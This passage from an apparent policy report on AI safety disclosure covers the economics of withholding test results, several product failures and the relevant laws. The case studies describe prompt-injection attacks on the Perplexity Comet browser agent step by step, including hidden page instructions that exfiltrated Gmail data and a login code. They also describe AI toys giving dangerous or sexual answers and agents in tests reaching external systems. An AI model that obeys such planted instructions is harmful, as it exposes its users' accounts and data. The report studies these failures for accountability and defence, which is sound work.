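| 90% | 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

When few firms test their products, most firms that publish no results have none to publish. Customers therefore hardly hold silence against a firm, and the few firms with bad results can hide them. As testing becomes normal, customers are more likely to suspect that a silent firm is hiding a bad result, so more firms publish. For example, a score of 30 may be worth hiding when half the firms have tested, but not when nine in ten have.

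Sellers can also withhold bad results without buyers knowing if tests are sometimes inconclusive. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller reports that a product is good but says nothing if it is bad or if the test was inconclusive, so buyers can't tell which. Tests of AI agents are often inconclusive. If an agent does no harm because it never finished its task, as happened with GPT-5.3 Codex in one scaffold, the result is little evidence of whether the agent is safe.

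Jung and Kwon identify one situation in which managers do reveal that they had been withholding evidence. Suppose a security researcher reports that a firm's shopping assistant followed the instructions in 60% of her malicious emails. A week later, the firm publishes a test from March in which the rate was 15%. The firm must have had that result before the researcher's report, and it published only once customers believed something worse.

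### A rule that makes firms say whether they tested

In Dye's version of the argument, firms can hide bad results because customers can't tell which firms have tested their products. A rule could remove that uncertainty by requiring every firm to say whether it has tested its product, even if it didn't have to publish the result.

If half of firms had been tested, the rule would have a large effect. Without it, customers value every silent firm at about 41, because they can't tell untested firms from those hiding low scores. Under the rule, they would value a firm that admitted it was untested at 50, the average for all untested firms. A firm that admitted to withholding a score would be in the situation Grossman and Milgrom describe, where customers assume the worst about withheld scores and firms therefore disclose them. Firms with scores below 41 would then publish them too.

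Under this rule, a firm with a score of 20 would prefer to claim it had never tested, since that would raise its standing to 50. The rule therefore needs a way to catch false denials, such as access to the firm's records. It also needs to define a test. Otherwise a firm could answer "yes" because a founder had sent the assistant a few hostile emails, or "no" after a month of informal attacks.

A less obvious problem is that the rule could discourage testing. Without it, a firm that tests can publish a good score and hide a bad one. At a threshold of 41.4, its average standing is

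$$50 + \frac{t^2}{200} \approx 58.6,$$

compared with 41.4 for a firm that doesn't test, so the test is worth about 17 points to it. Under the rule, a tested firm must in effect reveal whatever it finds, and its average standing is 50. An untested firm gets 50 as well. A firm that cared only about its standing would then refuse to pay anything for a test.

Real customers might reasonably be harsher on a firm that admits it hasn't tested, because a firm that tests can find and fix flaws before anyone is hurt. If they valued an untested assistant at 35, testing would gain a firm 15 points on average, even under the rule. Such a rule would therefore work best alongside a duty to test, or with large customers who won't buy an untested agent. Whether costly testing leads sellers to test too little or too much is an old question in this literature, and *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom,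 2008) treats it as one of the main ones.

Recent theory suggests that secrecy may protect sellers less than Dye's argument implies. In Dye's model, chance determines whether a firm has information. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) instead studies a sender who acquires information in secret and has limited scope to misreport it. In this model, the receiver ends up as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. That outcome requires a very sceptical receiver, but the office manager had not thought to ask whether anyone tested the assistant.

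### Penalties for publishing only the good news

Critics can also try to shame or punish firms that publish selectively. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) built what they believed was the first economic model of greenwashing. They define it as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad, so that its image becomes too favourable. One of their examples is an American government programme that let electricity companies report cuts in greenhouse gases from individual projects and ignore their total emissions. Participating companies reported reductions between 1995 and 2003, while their total emissions rose. A true report on one project made a company look better than it was, roughly as a true report on a model can make an agent built on it look safer than it is.

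The model translates easily to the shopping assistant. Say there are two tests, one of payments and one of malicious emails. The assistant passes each with probability $r$. A pass is worth $u$ to the firm and a failure is worth $d$. The firm learns each result with probability $\theta$, and it can withhold a result but can't lie about one. If it publishes a single pass and nothing else, an activist investigates. With probability $\alpha$, a firm that was hiding a failure is caught and pays a penalty $P$. Lyon and Maxwell compare the expected penalty with the most a firm could gain from hiding a failure:

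$$\eta = \frac{\alpha P}{u-d}.$$

A firm that knows it passed one test and failed the other can publish both results, only the pass, or neither. If $\eta = 0$, it always publishes only the pass. If $\eta$ is at least 1, it never publishes only the pass, but it may publish nothing instead.

To see why, let a pass be worth 100 and a failure 0, and let the firm have an even chance of learning each result. Customers think well of this firm and expect it to pass each test with 80% probability. If it publishes both results, they value it at 100. If it says nothing, they value it at about 133, because they assume it probably doesn't know its results. If it publishes only the pass, they value it at about 167. (Five in six of the firms that publish a single pass really don't know their other result and are worth 180 on average, and one in six is hiding a failure and is worth 100.)

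With no penalty, the firm publishes only the pass. Once the expected penalty exceeds 33, the firm may publish nothing, and above about 53 it always stays silent. It never publishes both results, however large the penalty. When the firm publishes nothing, the lone pass no longer misleads customers, but they also lose the only true result they had.

If a firm has a poor reputation and customers expect it to pass each test with only 20% probability, silence is worth about 22 to it, compared with 100 for publishing both results. The firm has an incentive to publish its one success, and an expected penalty of 20 is enough to make it publish the failure too. A penalty of 60 would therefore lead the disreputable firm to publish both results and the reputable firm to publish neither.

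Lyon and Maxwell call firms of the first kind "uninformed greens" and those of the second kind "informed browns". When penalties are high, the boundary between them is

$$r = \frac{1}{2-\theta}.$$

In the example, $\theta$ is 0.5 and the boundary is 0.67. If the firm had a 90% chance of learning each result, the boundary would rise to 0.91, and the reputable firm would publish both results after all. Customers would know that it had probably tested, so they would suspect a bad result if it stayed silent. Penalties for selective disclosure should therefore work better on agent builders that are known to test their products.

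In this model, better internal records don't benefit a firm and only make it harder to plead ignorance later. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that they leave out the practical benefits of such records, which for a builder of AI agents would include finding flaws early. They cite Delmas, who found that many American firms avoided an international standard for environmental management because they wanted to limit public access to their internal information. A builder might avoid keeping detailed logs of its agent's failures for the same reason.

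### What experiments and markets show

Dranove and Jin reviewed evidence from healthcare, education and finance and found that unravelling, in which all but the worst sellers voluntarily disclose their quality, often fails in practice. Trade associations don't act as if they expect it either. The National Restaurant Association strongly opposed compulsory hygiene grades in Los Angeles County in 1998, although the industry should have welcomed them if only the worst restaurants had anything to fear from openness.

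A laboratory experiment suggests that firms may withhold unfavourable evidence because doing so works. In the simple game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders published favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would react, and they withheld information because they expected it to work. This can happen even when receivers know that the sender has information, so requiring firms to say whether they had tested their products would not fully solve the problem.

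Buyers of AI agents get little feedback that would make them more sceptical. The studio could use the assistant for a year without receiving a malicious email. If a client's contract did leak, the office manager might never trace the leak to the assistant.

The evidence on penalties comes mostly from environmental reporting. Lyon and Maxwell cite interviews in which managers worried that promoting their good deeds would look self-serving, and many said they did little or no such promotion. This fits the prediction that criticism makes some firms go quiet. They also cite Reid and Toffel, who found that shareholder resolutions did more to make firms disclose climate information in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil, than in others. A 2016 LSE article on thousands of companies in 46 countries likewise concludes that scrutiny from civil society is a key influence on selective disclosure.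 None of these studies is about AI. The closest evidence on agents is the Index's count of missing results, which doesn't resolve the uncertainty Dye described or show whether builders exploit it.

### Where the models fit AI products poorly

When a firm publishes nothing, customers in these models of disclosure have only its silence to judge by. The office manager also has the laboratory's system card. If she takes the foundation model's good results as a guide to the assistant, she might expect a score of 80 from a firm that has published nothing. Every tested firm scoring below 80 would then do better to keep quiet, whereas Dye's argument puts the limit at 41 when half of firms have been tested. Good evidence about foundation models could in this way reduce the evidence published about products, without anyone having planned it.

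The models also assume that customers can check and compare what firms publish, but there is no agreed scale for the safety of an agent. One builder may report that its agent obeyed 15% of malicious emails and another that its agent obeyed 8%, when the second builder's test emails were much easier to resist. If customers can't tell that the tests differed, the more honest builder loses sales by publishing, even if customers are sceptical of firms that publish nothing.

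Lyon and Maxwell also assume that the truth about every firm eventually comes out, but it may never come out if nobody notices an agent's failures. They don't model image advertising or a firm's choice of what to work on. A slogan such as "easy to trust" contains no result that an activist could compare with one the firm withheld, so a penalty for selective disclosure might push firms towards vaguer claims instead of silence.

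Finally, withholding evidence sometimes protects customers. If the firm had not yet fixed the flaw, publishing the 30 emails its assistant obeyed would show thieves how to exploit it. Builders can reasonably withhold the text of successful attacks for a time. They have much less reason to withhold the figure of 30 out of 200, from which an attacker would learn little except that an attack may be worth trying.

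## Failures in products built on tested models

When a builder publishes no tests of its product, outsiders may first learn how the product behaves from a security researcher or a consumer group. For each report, one can ask what was known about the model, who had tested the product, what the company claimed, which layer failed and what changed afterwards.

### Perplexity Comet

Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, can read web pages, search the user's browsing history and operate sites where the user is logged in. Staufer and colleagues rated its autonomy the highest in the AI Agent Index. Once a user had started it, Comet worked on its own, without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent has. The researchers found no safety evaluation, no outside testing and no containment beyond defences against prompt injection.

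Perplexity had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet in April 2025, before the product's launch. The firm published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), seven weeks after the Index's cut-off date. The Index's "None found" was therefore right about the public record, but Comet shows that a product with that entry may have been tested privately.

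Trail of Bits mapped how data could move between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, then built five attacks. Each attack began when a user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, and ended with the user's Gmail messages on the attacker's server. One page had a fake bot check that required the assistant to copy text from an "abuse detection page", which redirected to Gmail. Another contained a message written to look as if it came from the user, saying that they had picked the wrong page and that the assistant could share personal information with the attacker's site.

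A third page contained a threat to shut the agent down if it performed badly. The testers had accidentally misspelt three words in the threat. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the threat as fraudulent and ignored it, so the attack worked only with the mistakes. Testing only the correctly spelt version would have missed this weakness in Comet's defences.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the same article that the firm's work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But on 25 July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported a very similar weakness to Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib describe the attack in *Agentic Browser Security*. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user clicked a button to summarise the page, the agent opened the user's Perplexity account and read the email address there. It requested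 a login code for that address, found the code in the user's Gmail, and posted both as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the account without the user doing anything more than that first click.

Chaikin and Sahib trace the failure to what this report calls the scaffold, which passed text from the page to the model without separating it from the user's request. Comet's permissions made the mistake serious. The agent could act on any site where the user was logged in, so the usual browser rules that stop one website from reading another's data gave no protection. Comet also did not ask the user before it read the login code or posted the reply. A laboratory that had only asked the model harmful questions would not have found these problems. Neither Brave nor Trail of Bits names the model they encountered in Comet, so a reader can't look up its system card.

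Perplexity acknowledged the problem and made a first fix within two days, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. The attack appeared to be blocked on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then added that further tests showed Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with attacks of this kind. Brave was building a similar agent, so it had a commercial reason to criticise Comet, but Perplexity's own response makes the finding hard to dismiss.

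Other researchers found different ways to attack Comet. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, quotes a report on "CometJacking", in which an attacker puts instructions in a web link that direct the agent to its memory of the user and to connected services, such as email and calendar. In October, the security company ActiveFence reported in *Perplexing* (2025) that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links, and Perplexity later raised its rating of the problem's severity. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed the whole industry to be at risk, and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

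The 2025 weaknesses were mainly a product failure, and Perplexity made it worse by not telling customers about a test that would have interested them. It could have kept the details of the attacks private and still warned them that a summary could expose their email.

Polley's statement is closer to safety washing. It may be literally true, if Perplexity blocked the five attacks that Trail of Bits built. But a reader would probably infer that Comet launched without the flaw that let a web page reach the user's Gmail. Brave showed otherwise in July, and the article neither mentions Brave's attack nor reports a retest of the fixes. By the four questions set out earlier, the statement is only mildly misleading, because it appears below a detailed account of how Comet failed and Trail of Bits adds that similar agents face similar attacks.

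### What Perplexity has disclosed since

Perplexity has since published much more about prompt injection. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Perplexity and two universities, is built from web pages that a deployed browser agent, presumably Comet, read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers started with about 1.09 million different pages that a filter had flagged as suspicious. Three language models each voted twice on every page, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages with at least four of the six votes. After further checks and rewriting the pages to protect privacy, they had 32,187 attacks from live websites, each paired with a copy of the page without the attack.

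These numbers show that attackers are already planting instructions for agents on ordinary websites. They can't be used to estimate how common such pages are, because a filter had already flagged every page in the sample as suspicious.

The researchers also trained a small detector to screen web pages before an agent reads them. When the pages were in HTML, it raised false alarms on 1.35% of clean pages and missed about 2% of attacks, a figure calculated from its accuracy. When the researchers converted the same pages to Markdown, a plainer text format, false alarms rose to 7.4% and missed attacks to about 6%. A builder who quoted only the HTML result would overstate how well the detector works in an agent that reads Markdown.

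Chen and colleagues then tested agents built on seven models, each with the same 1,024 tasks. They first tried the attack as they had found it. If it failed, a set of language models analysed the agent's behaviour and revised the attack, for up to 64 attempts in all. Some attacks were meant only to change the agent's answer, and others to make it change something else, such as a file or a message.

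| Model in the agent | Original attack succeeded | Original or revised attack succeeded | Same, for attacks meant to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The last two columns show the percentage of tasks on which at least one attempt worked, not the success rate per attempt. A company could truthfully advertise that its agent resisted 99.5% of real attacks from live websites, even if an attacker who kept trying could succeed on most tasks. Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5 have almost identical results in the first column, but an attacker who wants to change a file would succeed about three times as often against Kimi K2.

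Comet was not among the seven agents, so these results don't show how often it follows instructions on a malicious page. A customer can learn a good deal from them about the attacks Comet may encounter and about one detector. Perplexity would be safety washing if it presented the detector's score as Comet's own, but the paper does not do that.

### A teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, reports that it was marketed as a friendly, conversational companion for children. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the annual toy report of the American consumer group PIRG, found that the bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025).

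OpenAI had published a lot about GPT-4o, including the work of the more than 100 outside red-teamers described earlier. But it told PIRG that it does not allow children under 13 to use any of its models, so its tests are poor evidence about the safety of a toy bear for young children. OpenAI's usage policies require companies that build on its models to "keep minors safe". OpenAI also offers these companies tools for detecting harmful content and monitors activity on its services, but PIRG could not establish whether toy makers were required to use the tools or whether they used them.

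PIRG bought four AI toys and could fully test three. It asked the toys about dangerous household objects and sensitive subjects, and checked privacy, parental controls and features that might keep a child talking. Combs (2025) quotes PIRG's findings that Kumma, a toy bear, "gave detailed instructions on how to light a match" and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations of more than ten minutes. The researchers had raised a sexual topic themselves, but AFP quotes them as saying they were surprised by how quickly the bear escalated and added new sexual concepts of its own.

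The other two toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the chatbot of that name, refused most questions about dangerous objects, and the Miko 3 robot often suggested asking a grown-up. Murray and colleagues thought that at least three of the four toys relied partly on OpenAI's technology, so the choice of supplier probably doesn't explain the difference. The instructions and filters that each toy maker added are a more likely cause. But the comparison was not controlled, because Curio and Miko did not make clear which models their toys used. The toys also gave different answers to the same question at different times, and PIRG presents its results only as a sample.

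After the report appeared in November 2025, FoloToy suspended sales of Kumma and then of all its products. It promised an internal audit of the model, content filters, data protection and "child-interaction safeguards", according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*. Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that OpenAI told PIRG it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies.

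Neither suspension seems to have lasted long. AFP found that customers could still buy the bear on FoloToy's website, now with a chatbot from a platform owned by the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Before the end of the month, a week or two after the news of OpenAI's suspension, Futurism reported that FoloToy had restarted sales and was offering two of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models as options to power the bear.

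FoloToy said it had added new safeguards and better filters, according to Fox News. That statement includes no test results, but it now has some outside support. PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report and found that FoloToy's Kumma had improved, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*.

Kumma seems better described as a product failure than as safety washing. Murray and colleagues write that people often assume everything on sale has been tested. If the definition of safety washing is read broadly enough to count that impression as a safety claim, FoloToy made one just by selling a bear for children. But almost every unsafe toy would then count as safety washing, and the term would add nothing to "unsafe toy". It would have been safety washing if FoloToy had used OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o to reassure parents.

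OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Someone who read its rule on users under 13 would not expect GPT-4o to be the default model in a teddy bear. This looks a little like the first meaning of safety washing, in which a company overstates its commitment. But OpenAI may not have known what FoloToy was selling, and it suspended the company after PIRG's report. OpenAI's published policy set rules for others to follow and was not evidence that anyone had checked the bear.

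### Toys with longer conversations and memories

PIRG's 2026 tests found similar faults in other toys. ConsumerAffairs reports that the GoLabs AI Panda gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives in a home. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny also suggested where to find dangerous objects, and both toys eventually produced sexually explicit material.

Both toys responded at first as if they were talking to a child, but stopped doing so as the conversation went on. R.J. Cross of PIRG says in KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that the rabbit's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. Adults had to question the toys at length to get these results, so the tests don't show how often a child would get them. But testing each toy with 100 separate questions, and restarting it after every answer, might have missed the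 problem entirely.

The panda had a long-term memory and could resume a conversation a month later. Cross says that switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards, so an older brother could spend an evening provoking it and leave it in that state for his four-year-old sister. The fault involves both the model, which responds differently late in a long conversation, and the maker's decision to keep that conversation in memory. Before the report, a parent who looked up the model's test scores would not have learned of either problem.

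Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings for the toys after PIRG contacted them. Cross wants AI companies to vet the toy makers that use their models, which would allow checks before the toys are sold. These were also product failures rather than safety washing, unless the makers had told parents that their safeguards worked in long conversations.

### Faults in the model itself

A careful product builder can still inherit a fault from the model. Chen and colleagues found some evidence of this in tests of agents. Attackers succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the 1,024 tasks (28%), although the researchers had revised the attacks separately for each model.

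They also gave 15 models the same attacked pages twice, once asking whether the page contained an attack and once as part of an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a malicious instruction during the task, the same model had identified the page as an attack when asked. Claude Sonnet 5 both identified and followed the attack on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5. A company could truthfully advertise its model's skill at spotting attacks, but that skill often doesn't stop the model from following them during a task. A company that builds on a rented model can add a separate detector or withhold permissions, but can't retrain the model.

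An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a simpler example, because it involved neither tools nor a malicious web page. OpenAI withdrew the update because it had made the model excessively flattering. If the twelve-person firm had built its shopping assistant on that version, the assistant could have praised the office manager's bad ideas even with every permission set correctly. A test of the model alone could have detected the problem, and sycophancy tests such as those that Ren and colleagues examined exist for this purpose, so the case is a reason to keep testing models thoroughly. The flattery was a model failure but not in itself safety washing, because the fault lay in the model's behaviour rather than in what OpenAI said about its safety.

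In several incidents in 2026, agents that laboratories were testing reached external systems, in some cases because the tests had been misconfigured. Proper isolation would have prevented this, which is further evidence that the setting in which an agent is used matters. But the laboratories were not selling these agents to customers as safe, so the incidents differ from the Comet and Kumma cases.

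### What case reports can show

A good case report shows how a failure happens and proves that it is possible, so one report is enough to refute a claim that an agent can't leak a user's email. Brave set out every step from a Reddit comment to a stolen login code, which let Perplexity attempt a fix and Brave check whether it worked.

Case reports can't show how often a product fails. Trail of Bits describes five successful attacks but doesn't say how many attempts failed, and nobody outside Perplexity knows how many pages Comet has summarised without trouble. Readers therefore can't tell whether the theft rate is closer to ten in a thousand uses, which would be alarming, or ten in a billion, which would make Comet safer than most email accounts.

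The failures that are found also depend on which products people choose to test. Brave was building a competing agent when it examined Comet, and PIRG tests toys in time for the Christmas season. Staufer and colleagues write that documented security incidents concentrate in browser agents, but their own counts give only weak support for this. Two of the five browser agents (40%) had known incidents or reported security concerns, compared with six of the other 25 (24%). If only one browser agent had had them, the share would be 20%, lower than for the other agents. Browser agents may be more vulnerable, or they may be easier for researchers to obtain and attack than an enterprise platform that requires a contract.

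Perplexity paid for the audit that produced some of the most detailed evidence against Comet, and it supported the audit's publication with a statement. The lack of similar reports about a product like HubSpot's Breeze is therefore only very weak evidence that it is safer.

The reports are most useful to the office manager at the design studio as a list of things to try. She could ask the twelve-person firm whether it has tested the shopping assistant by telling it to summarise an email containing hidden instructions, and whether the assistant can read login codes. She can't use Comet's record to estimate how often her own assistant would obey such instructions.

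## What the law requires of models, products and safety claims

The main AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois don't require the twelve-person firm to answer if the office manager asks whether anyone has tested the shopping assistant against malicious emails. Most of the testing and disclosure requirements in these laws apply to companies that train large models. More general laws on advertising, data protection and investment do apply to the firm, and some restrict what it can say about safety even if it has never run a test.

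### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from a product, which it calls an AI system. According to its recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components, such as a user interface.

Duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers must document their models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. The twelve-person firm is therefore entitled to information about the laboratory's model, but the Act doesn't make the firm pass it on to the design studio. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, have testers attack it, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents.

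Duties on products depend mainly on what the product is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control. The provider of a high-risk system must test it before selling it, design it so that people can oversee it, and protect it against attacks. The provider must also tell the deployer how accurate and robust the system was in tests. The AI Agent Index found similar evidence missing for most agents. But the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

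An assistant that shops and answers email is in neither group, so the later dates don't affect it. The Act bans some manipulative practices in any product. It also requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which could matter when the assistant writes to sellers. Neither rule requires testing the assistant with malicious emails. But if the studio started using the assistant to rank job applicants by their emails, that use would be high-risk. The studio would then take on the legal duties of a provider because it had changed the assistant's purpose, even though the software was the same.

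The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply, partly bridges the gap between models and products. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, not the systems built on them, but developers who follow it should still consider the software that others may foreseeably build a model into. When they evaluate the model, they should give it scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use, based on the products they plan and what they know about similar models.

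A laboratory that does this will produce better evidence than one that only asks its model questions. But the chapter covers large-scale risks, chiefly help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It does not cover the leak of a client's contract. The laboratory would also be testing a scaffold it chose itself, which may behave quite differently from the firm's.

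The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to what the office manager wants. It requires a company that handles personal data to test regularly whether its security measures work. If the firm handles such data on the studio's behalf, it must also give the studio the information needed to show that it complies, and allow audits. The office manager could reasonably argue that the required testing includes a test with malicious emails, but the regulation doesn't name such a test or require the firm to publish anything.

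### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model, and it is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

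The twelve-person firm would not become a frontier developer by adjusting a rented model, because only the computing power that the firm itself uses counts towards the threshold. If it used $10^{20}$ operations for extra training, that would be a millionth of the threshold.

A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in a system card.

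The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for "combination with other software", so the laboratory deploys its model when it rents it to the firm. If the firm later connects the assistant to a payment card, the product becomes riskier, but nobody has to produce a new report because the model hasn't changed. The same seems true when a large developer builds a new agent on a model it has already released.

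SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. By implication, harm through an agent counts if the model materially contributed, so a laboratory can't ignore the possibility that someone will build its model into an agent that carries out a cyberattack.

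New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same definitions as California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The laws also differ slightly in what large developers must publish about managing catastrophic risk. California requires them to describe how they "approach" ten subjects, while the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same ten. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), buying an ordinary AI application doesn't automatically make a business subject to the developer requirements.

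Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an annual audit of large developers by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists requirements for publishing the audit results.

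The auditor will check whether the developer complies with its obligations. That should make it harder for a developer to publish a safety framework and ignore it, which is the first meaning of safety washing. A buyer could still misunderstand the result, as with the security certificates on HubSpot's trust page. The statement "Independently audited under Illinois law" would be true of the developer but would not show how often the shopping assistant obeys a malicious email.

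Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern those who certify or audit AI. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and that certified developers gain a defence in some injury lawsuits. A product builder could have sought certification for its own product but would not have been required to. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but did not itself require an audit of any product.

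States regulate products directly when they are targeting a particular harm. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a New York law that requires operators of AI companions to remind users regularly that they are talking to a bot and to try to detect suicidal thoughts. A later New York law, effective June 2027, restricts emotionally manipulative and sycophantic responses to minors. The company that runs the chatbot can't satisfy these rules by citing the laboratory's system card.

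### Why legislators began with models

Lawmakers have good reasons to start with models. Only a few companies train the largest ones, while many build products on them, so a regulator with a small staff can supervise the developers far more closely. A fault in a model can affect every product that uses it, and a company that rents the model can't retrain it. With a threshold in computing power, a developer knows before training starts whether the law will apply. California's legislature also wanted to follow the most advanced systems without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

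The argument is strongest for dangerous capabilities. If a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, many of the products built on it probably can too, so it makes sense to test for that ability once, before release. The argument is much weaker for malicious emails, payments and memory, because the product builder chooses the tools and permissions. Gringras also found in experiments that a new paragraph of instructions can change a model's safety score considerably. A regulator who supervises only the laboratory won't learn whether the twelve-person firm let its assistant read login codes.

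Consumer law, contracts and data protection already deal with ordinary product failures to a large extent, which someone could cite as a reason to regulate models first. But they mostly apply after something has gone wrong or someone has made a misleading claim. Outside the high-risk categories and a few specific harms, a builder can usually sell an untested agent legally if it makes no false claims about the agent.

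Laws on AI models may give firms material for safety washing. Once every new frontier model comes with a legally required report, any firm that pays to use one can mention the report in its advertising. This is a reason to add duties for products while continuing to supervise models. A legislature could keep those duties proportionate, for example by requiring tests only for agents that can spend money or send messages without approval, and by letting small builders use a standard set of tests.

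### What the FTC treats as misleading

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about any product, including products that use AI. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. The FTC judges the overall impression of an advertisement, so a literally true sentence can be deceptive. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline.

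Under a second policy, the FTC's *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984), a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the kind of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts would expect. If an advertisement refers to a level of support, as "tests prove" does, the company must have at least that much.

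The FTC applied these ideas to AI in its case against Evolv, which sells security scanners to schools and other venues. Evolv had advertised that its scanners used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. According to the complaint of November 2024, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used in a stabbing. After officials raised the sensitivity, half of the alarms were false. The case shows why a claim has to hold for a product as customers will use it. A scanner may find more knives at one setting and raise fewer false alarms at another, but a school that reads the advertisement expects both at the same setting. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about what its scanners could detect and let certain schools cancel their contracts.

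IntelliVision is a closer parallel to a model developer, because its facial recognition software goes into other products, such as home security systems. It claimed that the software was free of racial and gender bias and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the training images came from only about 100,000 people and that the company lacked the evidence to support its claims about bias. The resulting order requires competent and reliable testing before IntelliVision makes such claims again, so a good result from a test run after an advertisement is published would not satisfy it.

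A third FTC case, from April 2025, concerned evidence that didn't cover the advertised use. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had built the underlying model for academic writing, and that the tool was right only 53% of the time in independent testing on general text. Using a chat test to support claims about an agent leaves a similar gap in the evidence, although that gap concerns tools or permissions rather than types of text.

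These companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The cases show how the FTC reasons about AI claims, but a judge might not agree with that reasoning in a new case. None of the cases concerned an agent with access to email or money.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so founders who misread the laboratory's system card could break the law by honest mistake.

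### Misleading statements under the frontier laws

SB 53 has its own, much narrower rule against misleading statements. The codified text, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. It also prohibits a large frontier developer from misleading people about whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither prohibition applies to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

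The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the good-faith exception among the amendments that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The enacted law sets the maximum at $1 million per violation. New York has an almost identical rule, but its penalty section mentions only large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller frontier developers that break the rule. Private individuals also have no right to sue under New York's act.

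The rule covers only the laboratory, and only what it says on certain subjects. SB 53 would apply if the laboratory lied about whether its model could help make a nerve agent, but probably not if it exaggerated how well the model resists malicious emails, unless the exaggeration concerned a catastrophe. The twelve-person firm is not a frontier developer, so nothing on its website could break the rule.

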